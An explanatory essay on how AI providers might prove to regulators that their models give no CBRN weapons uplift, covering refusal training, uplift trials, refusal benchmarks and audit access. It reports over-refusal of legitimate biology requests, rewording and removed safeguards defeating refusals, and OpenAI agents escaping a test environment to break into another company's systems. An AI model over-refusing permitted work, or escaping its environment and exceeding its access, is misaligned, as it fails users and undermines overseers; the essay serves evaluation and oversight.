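# How an AI provider could prove to regulators that its model does not help people build weapons

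## What exactly has to be proved

Large language models are the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions on almost any subject, including the science behind chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their providers forbid customers to use them for such weapons and say that the models refuse to help. A regulator who wants to check that claim must first decide what it means.

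The quantity that matters is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm when they use the model compared with what they could do without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of an unreleased model at Amazon, used public tools such as a search engine as the baseline. A count of refusals, meaning responses in which the model declines a request, does not measure uplift, though it is tempting to use one because refusals are easy to count and uplift is hard to measure.

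Cyber attacks are a separate hazard with separate tests. They are relevant to CBRN weapons mainly because the best-documented outside inquiry so far into an AI company's safety failure concerned a cyber attack.

### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text. That text includes ordinary chemistry and biology, which are the source of the model's CBRN capability, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The model learns to refuse requests only in later training. The developer shows it examples of good replies, then has it write its own replies, which a second model scores. This training shifts the model towards replies that score well.

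*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models to handle unsafe requests. The score depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so the model learned to sort requests by the intent their wording suggested. This made its behavior brittle. OpenAI's o3 model refused one request but fully answered a differently worded one that asked for the same information. The replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, gives each reply a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product $h \times s$. A seriously unsafe reply has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A reply that stays general, or that declines and suggests something safe, can still get a high reward. This is probably a better way to train a model, but it makes a refusal count harder to interpret,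 because many replies are neither refusals nor full answers.

Other work also traces refusals to wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on stock apologies makes models more sensitive to superficial cues, which leads them to refuse harmless requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that lets it carry out tasks. These systems refused a significant share of routine biology requests and failed to recognise many concealed hazards.

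Refusal training is one safeguard among several. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful help from the service, access safeguards, which keep dangerous users off it, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), companies run software that detects and blocks suspicious queries, vet customers who want advanced capabilities, and monitor account activity.

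A case from Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 involved several of these layers. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, a classifier (a program that sorts text into permitted and suspect) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the platform that had relayed the request later returned under new identities.

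### A model can refuse and still help

Some replies start with a refusal and then comply. A program that looks for apologies would count these as safe. The grading rubric in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) already had a category for messages that refuse at first and may then comply.

The harder problem is help that arrives in harmless-looking pieces. In its biosecurity strategy, RAND (2026), an American research organisation, argues for detection systems that can flag activity that looks innocent piece by piece but alarming as a whole. In another of Anthropic's cases reported by Business Standard, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Safety classifiers kept the researcher away from the more capable models, but weaker models helped with data analysis and study design. Anthropic judged the uplift limited. That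 may well be right, but it is the provider's own estimate, and counting blocked requests would not have produced it.

At least as often, a model answers a question fully but adds nothing to what a search engine offers. Much of the early scepticism about AI and biological weapons rested on this point. In the Amazon study, experts rated between 19 and 69 per cent of the model's assistance, depending on the domain, as equal to or better than an expert's instruction. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain. A laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant uplift. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that four participants with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet.

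"It's all on the internet" is still not a safe general answer. In an interview for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio drew a stark distinction between receiving the information already put together and probably failing to find the pieces. Whether that difference amounts to uplift depends on the model, the weapon and the person, so someone has to measure it.

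### Five claims in one sentence

"Our model does not give weapons uplift" packs together several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The model cannot help.** Even an unsafeguarded version, with refusals and filters removed, would add nothing that matters. Capability tests and uplift studies with human participants bear on this.
2. **The model could help, but the safeguards block the help.** The evidence is refusal tests, together with the reports of red teams, people whom the company or a government engages to get harmful help out of the safeguarded system.
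3. **The system that evaluators tested is the one in service.** Test results cannot settle this, however good they are. It takes technical proof, such as a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running.
4. **The safeguards stay effective after release.** Here a regulator needs logs, monitoring and repeated tests.
5. **The people who report all this are believable.** That depends on outside evaluators, on how much the company lets them see, and on who pays them.

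A provider that can show its model is incapable of helping people build weapons does not need to show that its safeguards work. Few leading providers can still show this, so for most of the strongest hosted models the case now rests on safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic provisionally declared its lower chemical and biological threshold crossed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, while Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below its own CBRN level. The two companies define their levels differently, so these results do not rank the models.

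Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Steph Guerra, who leads this work at RAND, says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove such models' safeguards. Once the model is released, the developer can no longer enforce any controls, so the only defence left is that the model is incapable of helping people build weapons.

### Why no test proves "never"

Suppose an evaluator sends a system $n$ harmful requests, drawn at random from some large pool, and gets no harmful answer. The true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero. With 95 per cent confidence the evaluator can say only that

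$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes a thousand tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent. After ten thousand such tests it could still be 0.03 per cent, which would mean 300 harmful answers in a million requests of the same kind. More testing lowers the upper bound on the failure rate but never brings it to zero. This matters more for a service than for a laboratory model because developers now deploy models to hundreds of millions of users, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out.

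The formula is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical tool. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tool to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Its main advance is a method for finding lower bounds, even where the true probability is extremely small. A lower bound can show that a system is unsafe, but to show that its model is safe, a provider needs an upper bound for prompts that nobody has tried yet.

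A worse problem than sample size is that the calculation assumes attackers draw their requests from the same pool as the evaluator, when they actually look for whatever works. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) expresses this as an inequality. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a given use of the system comes from an attacker, $\sigma$ the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and $\lambda$ the least harm that such an answer does. The expected harm per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however rarely the filter errs on ordinary traffic. Red-team exercises provide evidence about $\sigma$, uplift studies about $\lambda$, and monitoring of real accounts about $\alpha$. If one red team fails completely, $\sigma$ is zero for that team, but another team may succeed.

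In the same paper, Amer and colleagues also prove that if a model can produce any finite string, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it breaks the rule. A list of banned phrases meets that condition, but a rule against text that leads its reader to do harm does not, at least for an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Regulators should not rely on this result too heavily, because no human is such a reader and the theorem does not apply to a service that caps the length of its replies. Amer and colleagues also stress that it sets no minimum for the average error rate. The statistical argument is enough to rule out "never", but the theorem gives a good reason to follow their advice that a rule that depends on the meaning or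 effect of an output should be written as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

Tests meant to show that a model cannot help people build weapons are also limited, because evaluators cannot ask anyone to build one and must set proxy tasks instead. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions that must hold before failure at a proxy task is reassuring. The evaluators must have thought of every route to harm that an attacker would find, success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the real task, and the tests must have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if a developer cannot justify these assumptions, the results show nothing about the model beyond its performance on those specific tests.

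### The claim a provider can prove

The provider has to prove a bound on residual risk, the risk left over with all safeguards in place. For example, it might claim that over the next six months, compared with internet search, this version of the service will raise the chance that a person without a biology degree produces and releases a known pathogen by no more than $x$. The usual way to present such a claim is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence under each claim.

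The claim has to specify the actor, the hazard, the model version and the period. Without the actor, it is either trivial or false, because, as Guerra told RAND, model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but will not by themselves slow down a state with a weapons programme. The AI Security Institute likewise wants developers to state which threat actors their safeguards are for. The claim must specify the hazard because results for one do not carry over to others. The Amazon model, for example, gave material uplift in one of four CBRN domains. The version and period matter because an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company adjusts the model and the software around it, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns.

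$x$ is the hardest term to get from a provider. In established safety-critical industries, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends the same for AI. That decision needs a number, or at least a scale. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to keep risks below "acceptable levels", but the policy scored 0 per cent for quantified risk tolerance in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Without a stated tolerance, a regulator has nothing to compare a bound with.

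### Who may see the evidence

Four parties have a stake in the proof: the provider, the regulator, the outside evaluator and the public. None of them can see everything.

The provider holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and guards them because a thief could run the model with no safeguards at all. It also holds the best record of actual misuse, its users' conversations, which others cannot see for privacy reasons. Anthropic said in its September report that providers have a view of real-world use "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", as quoted in the Scripps News article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Even so, when Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity, it could not be certain whether the people behind them meant harm.

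Outside evaluators have reason to keep their test questions from the provider, which could otherwise train the model to pass. Publishing the most hazardous questions, or a full account of the threats behind them, would instruct people who want to build weapons. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to release their assumptions for public scrutiny, but make an exception for such hazardous material. The public therefore sees the least, even though it bears the risk. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the details are rightly confidential, and conclude that openness alone cannot create trust. They would give the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

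The company mostly decides how much an outsider gets to see. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the investigation that followed when OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The company has some reason to be cautious, because even ordinary query access can let an outsider extract training data or copy a model's abilities. But under those terms, a regulator would still have to rely on the company for much of what it wanted to check.

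There is a more encouraging precedent for CBRN weapons. Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* reports that SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its results, calling this the first review of its kind. The public can rely on such a review without seeing the material behind it, provided the reviewer is independent. Funding can complicate that independence. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, whose aims include ensuring that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies pay in full, they will provide two thirds of that money, and their models are part of the problem the lab studies.

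## Measuring whether the model adds to a person's ability

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the model to some people and withhold it from others, set everyone the same task, and compare how they do. Drug trials work the same way. Uplift studies share most of their problems and also have to rely on proxy tasks.

### How a study works

Evaluators first choose what kind of person to test. For the chemical and biological parts of the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one college course in the subject but had not completed a major or minor in it. They reasoned that someone with no training could not act on the model's advice, while an expert could manage without it. They also say that including experts would inflate the measured effect, but this is doubtful. If experts are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, their existing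 skill should raise both groups' scores about equally, and the difference between the groups still measures what the model adds.

The next choice is the baseline, usually internet search. Keeping AI out of the baseline takes some effort now that search engines show AI-written summaries. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial with 153 novices. The researchers blocked all the AI tools they knew of for the control group, along with email and messaging, but four of the 76 people in that group said afterwards that they had occasionally used AI. Excluding those four from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

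Researchers then assign participants at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from people who don't. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician do this using a public source of random numbers, so that others could check the assignment.

The choice of task probably matters most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) lists several requirements. The task has to be safe however badly it goes, and it should resemble what the actor of concern would have to do. Very few people should be able to finish it without the model, so that there is room for improvement. It should split into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and its outcome should depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement.

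Graders should not know which participants had the model. Hong and colleagues mixed the two groups' samples before grading, and the two coordinators who knew the assignments did no grading. Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations will always have some effect on the results.

Finally, the evaluators need a rule, written down before they see the results, for deciding whether the model gave uplift. Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if at least one measure of plan quality satisfied

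$$p < \frac{0.05}{m} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta \ge 0.1R.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, $m$ is the number of comparisons, $\Delta$ is the gain in the average score and $R$ is the range of the scale. The first condition guards against large differences that arise by chance, which become more likely as evaluators make more comparisons. The second excludes differences too small to matter.

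A rule fixed in advance can still be changed later in some cases. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the laboratory work had ended, because their own staff could not reach the original mark with the materials supplied. Nobody analysing the data knew at that point which participants had used the models, so the new mark could not have been chosen to favour a particular result.

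### Why evaluators remove the safeguards first

Evidence that a model cannot help people build weapons has to come from testing it without its safeguards. If participants gain nothing from a model that still has them, researchers cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or refused to use it. If it refused, the finding holds only until somebody discovers a jailbreak. Red teams can test the safeguards separately.

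Studies have followed this principle to different degrees. According to Gupta and colleagues, a trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 included a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3, which is trained to help but not to refuse. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers on the models they supplied, which leaves refusal training in place. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices models that still had safeguards, and 89.6 per cent of those novices did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. The paper's abstract says that they "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim, since some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

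Removing refusals is only part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49 and novices with models scored 0.25. On LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. The novices asked poor questions or ignored good answers. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, assisted novices beat the best model.

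The laboratory trial has the same weakness. Participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, participants who used the models more did not do better, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

Good elicitation therefore requires the strongest available version of the model, the tools an attacker could connect to it, users who have learned to work with it, and enough time. Evaluators should also test the model on its own, because an attacker can give it a whole task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation. The usual shortcuts in elicitation make a model look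 less capable than it is, which suits a developer that wants to release it, so a regulator should ask how hard the evaluators tried before looking at the score.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had internet access, and 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

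Completion rates were 5.2 per cent with models (four people) and 6.6 per cent without (five people). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Most of the more detailed results favored the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group had completed the step.

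The models did worst on the DNA work, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text cannot.

Romero-Severson and colleagues had earlier run a similar but much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. A difference this large could still be due to chance. If the model had made no difference, a random split of the four successes would put three or more in the model group 26 per cent of the time.

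The paper's totals after a second attempt are four out of five and, for the internet group, three out of five. The internet group's total is inconsistent with the paper's own account, in which only one more person in that group succeeded, making two. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the final totals are weak evidence of what either group could do unaided. The researchers call the study a pilot and do not claim to have shown uplift. Its most useful findings are about the mistakes people made. An earlier version of the experiment used a model with video and audio, which repeatedly told people to press red buttons on machines that had none.

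Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should collect rich descriptions of where the model helps rather than aim for statistical significance. That is sensible advice for a developer trying to understand its model. But a regulator deciding whether to approve a model needs a number with a margin of error, and a study with ten participants is too small to provide one.

### What a null result rules out

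The larger trial does not rule out that chatbots help novices in the laboratory. Its interval includes both a model that cuts the completion rate to a quarter and one that multiplies it by 2.6, from 6.6 to about 17 per cent.

Hardly anyone finished, which made an effect hard to detect. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a set of refusal tests for biology, also notes the high failure rate in both groups and interprets the partial progress as a sign of some uplift. The advice to choose tasks that almost nobody can do without the model works well if the model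 makes a dramatic difference, but if the effect is moderate, nearly everyone in both groups fails and researchers learn little.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the models multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it carries less weight than the planned one, but it is probably the best single summary of the trial. It indicates that, for novices with those models, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that access is unlikely to multiply success by much more than two and a half.

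A provider that wants to show an absence of uplift needs a different kind of trial. The one by Hong and colleagues was a superiority trial, built to detect a benefit if there was one. When such a trial finds nothing, the burden of proof has not moved. The provider should instead name the largest uplift it considers tolerable and show that the whole interval lies below it. Let $q$ be the completion rate without the model, and suppose that the model truly adds nothing. For an 80 per cent chance of showing that it less than doubles the rate, the usual approximation requires

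$$n \approx \frac{2(1-q)}{q}\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\ln 2}\right)^2$$

people in each group. With $q = 0.066$, that is about 460 people per group, six times as many as in the actual trial, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory. Few developers will pay for this before every release. They could choose tasks with higher success rates, or count steps completed, but then someone has to argue from partial progress to the risk that a person finishes.

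### Novices with questions and plans

The measured effects are larger for tasks done away from the laboratory bench. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having models and only the internet. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or with only the internet.

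With models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Applying it to the starting accuracy gives

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1+0.22}\approx 0.18,$$

so accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. That is still a big effect, and its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87 for the odds ratio) is well clear of 1. On three of the four tests with scores from human experts, the assisted novices did better than the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

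The study has several weaknesses. It alternated people between conditions instead of assigning them at random, and a few participants found the questions of two public tests posted online. The models also did not help on one set of problems, a long virology design exercise, where people without them scored 0.58 and people with them scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect the reason is that everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information, and a person who already has it gains less. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise, so it is weak evidence either way.

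To test planning, Gupta and colleagues asked 527 people to write attack plans in the role of a fictional attacker with a fixed budget. Sixty-seven experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. In each of the four CBRN domains, one group wrote plans without the model, another wrote them with it, and a third wrote them without it on the first day and revised them with it on a second. This design let the researchers separately measure the model's help in creating a plan from scratch and in improving an existing one.

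In at least one domain, the model significantly changed the scores for created plans and revised plans in opposite directions. For chemical weapons, it improved the operational side of existing plans, such as avoiding detection, but not their science. A study that measured only one kind of help could easily miss the other.

However, no group revised its plans without the model. People usually improve their work when given four more hours, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Comparing people who wrote new plans with and without the model isolates its effect better.

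The decision rule also requires a significant and sufficiently large gain in both creating and improving plans. This makes false alarms rarer, but a model that greatly helped only people starting from nothing would not be flagged. Gupta and colleagues judged that the radiological domain met the rule, though the significant gain they describe is in creating plans. A regulator would want to see the results for both tasks before accepting the one positive finding or the three negative ones.

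A second criterion compared the experts' estimates of success with historical records of attempted attacks. The average radiological plan had an estimated 23 per cent chance of delivering a weapon, against a threshold of 7 per cent. For chemical plans, the estimate was 11 per cent and the threshold 55 per cent. The thresholds reflect how often past plotters managed to deliver a weapon, and the radiological one is based on three cases out of 42. Part of the contrast between the domains is therefore due to the historical record rather than the model.

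After the radiological finding, Amazon trained the model further on the kinds of help it had given and updated its content filter. In a repeat of the study, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The service improved, but the result changes what Amazon can claim because the repeat, unlike the first study, measured what the model would do with its new safeguards in place rather than what it could do.

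### Why the results differ

The laboratory trial and the computer-based study both gave people OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models does not explain the gap between their results. The tasks explain more of it. A model can often answer a biology question outright, but in a laboratory task the person still has to keep living cells alive. The participants also differed, as some of those recruited by Zhang and colleagues had experience of testing language models. Finally, a single outcome that almost nobody reaches is a much less sensitive measure than a score on a set of questions.

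Both results can therefore be right. Models of that generation helped novices a lot with finding and applying knowledge, and perhaps a little with physical work. How much this matters for weapons depends on whether knowledge or physical work is what holds attackers back, and none of these studies measured that. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody carried out the plans written for Amazon.

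An uplift study with novices also does not show a regulator how much the model helps people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people in the five biological misuse cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were working scientists, whom novice studies exclude. Anthropic said that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but could not show that anyone would use it for a weapon.

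### What developers report about their own models

Companies use capability thresholds to make decisions from results like these. The thresholds are levels of ability at which a company's own policies call for stronger safeguards. Companies report most of their findings in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

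A regulator can take the first half of that finding more or less at face value, because it commits the company to expensive safeguards. The second half needs more support, because it spares the company further expense and depends on a definition that the company controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy since the previous report. A company can have good reasons for such a change, but "below the threshold" may then mean different things in different reports.

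The developers' own trials are mostly small. In a summary of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 OpenAI study with 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic's 2024 trial had 30 experts and found no significant effect. Its 2025 trial had eight to ten people per condition. Anthropic reported, with no test of significance, that Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70.

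The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that, a year later, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 as not capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, and said this was why its safeguards were lighter than those on newer models. This seems to conflict with the 2.53 figure, but the two are compatible if the trial's participants were less skilled, since a model that hardly helps an expert can still help a beginner considerably.

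Findings also go out of date. Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Romero-Severson and colleagues all tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic says its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. A provider that cites the trial in late 2026 as evidence about a current model is relying on old results from weaker models.

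### Open-weight models

If a hosted model is found to provide uplift, the provider can add safeguards. Safeguards on an open-weight model do not last, because users can remove them cheaply, as RAND found. Amazon's changes, for example, would not protect released weights, because users could train away the new refusals and run the model without the filter. The provider of an open-weight model can therefore claim only that the model cannot help, and that claim has to hold for every modified version that people with moderate resources could make.

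Refusal rates for these models therefore describe only the models as released. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests. That figure is relevant to ordinary users who leave the model unchanged, but not to someone who retrains it to comply. The relevant evidence for that case would be an uplift study in which the evaluators first removed the model's refusals and trained it further on the subject matter.

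The baseline causes more trouble here than anywhere else. Reflection AI also ran an uplift trial with 20 participants, in which it compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model from another company, and found no statistically significant difference. There is a reasonable argument for such a comparison. If an equally capable model is already free to download, holding back a new one prevents little harm. But suppose that $p_0$ is a novice's chance of success with internet search alone, and $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_k$ are the chances with each successive open model. If every developer compares its model only with the one before, the measured uplifts add up to

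$$(p_1-p_0)+(p_2-p_1)+\dots+(p_k-p_{k-1}) = p_k-p_0.$$

A regulator should ask for a comparison with the best open model already available, to judge what this release changes, and one with internet search alone, to judge whether the model helps people build weapons. With only the first comparison, the increase from each release can stay below any threshold while the total across releases grows well past it.

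## Counting refusals, and what a refusal rate proves

If a model could give uplift, the simplest evidence that its safeguards work is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the system declines. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives a rate of 98.0 per cent on a set of biology requests as part of the case for releasing Muse Spark. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, made a refusal rate a condition of release. What a refusal rate proves depends on which requests the evaluators sent, how many, and how they judged the replies.

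### How to build a refusal test

A refusal test needs requests that the system should refuse, legitimate requests that resemble them, a grader to classify each reply, and a rule for turning the grades into a score. *BioTIER*, SecureBio's refusal test for biology, has all four.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the test's 542 requests, and each request passed three rounds of expert review. Models should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. Of these, 249 concern the narrow set of topics that could lead to a catastrophe. The other 149 concern research with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse, which SecureBio would open to vetted scientists. Models should answer the remaining 144, many of which the specialists deliberately made similar to requests that should be refused. The specialists also varied the tone, length and apparent expertise of the requests so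 that a model could not pass by reacting to alarming words.

If the provider's interface reports that it blocked a request, the reply counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models from different companies vote on whether the reply contains the specific details the user asked for. A reply that gives those details with a warning still counts as an answer, and one that gives only general information counts as a refusal. This rule works well for models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to stay general instead of declining outright. One weakness is that an empty reply also counts as a refusal, so a technical fault could improve a model's score.

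SecureBio sent every request ten times and reported the average share of correct behavior for each of the two sets. It did not test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, and it did not check whether the answers were accurate. The paper describes the result as an upper bound on access to information, but that is true only for people who ask directly, since someone with a jailbreak might get more.

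### What the tests found

The 52 models came from ten developers. Their refusal rates on the hazardous set ranged from 5.6 per cent, for an open-weight model, to 96.4 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1 per cent. Models from the same company also differed widely. Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused only 41.1 per cent, so a statement that "Claude refuses" means little unless it specifies the model.

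A single theme, which SecureBio does not identify, accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the requests wrongly answered by each of the four models with the highest refusal rates. Most of the 52 models answered every request in that theme. A regulator who saw only an average refusal rate of 95 or 96 per cent would not know that the same model refused very few requests on one subject.

On 2 July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, SecureBio repeated the test on four models with the same requests and grading.

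| Model | Hazardous requests refused, May | Hazardous requests refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The refusal rates of three of the four models changed by 12 points or more, though the models' names stayed the same. In May, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from Google's interface, but by July nearly all of them did, so Google had evidently changed the system around the model. A refusal rate should therefore be reported with the test date as well as the model name.

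Tech Against Terrorism published results in July 2026 from a pilot of a broader test, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list. Each model had one chance to reply to each request, with no follow-up and no jailbreak.

The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. A grader that looked only for signs of reluctance could have reported a refusal rate of 72 per cent. About a third of all replies gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. The evaluators judged this by collecting what a competent person could find online and grading how much the replies added. This comparison comes closer to measuring uplift than a count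 of refusals does, although nobody tried to use the help.

The overall figure covers 27 models, including two that outsiders had modified to remove their refusals. These two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 fully refused about 61 per cent.

The pilot also measured how much the result depends on the test's design. When the evaluators changed the stated purpose of a request but not its technical content, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. The models refused around 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. A company that picks its own requests can therefore honestly report very different refusal rates for the same model.

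### Refusing too much is also an error

A system that refused everything would score 100 per cent on any set of hazardous requests. The test therefore also includes legitimate requests that resemble hazardous ones, because the refusal rate on hazardous requests alone doesn't show whether the system can tell the two apart.

Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the requests in BioTIER's legitimate set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more hazardous requests than any other model, answered only 76.3 per cent of the legitimate ones, the lowest share. Its wrong refusals clustered near the boundary between legitimate and hazardous requests, so SecureBio attributes them to strictness in borderline cases rather than a general tendency to refuse biology questions. They still make the model less useful to scientists who work near that boundary.

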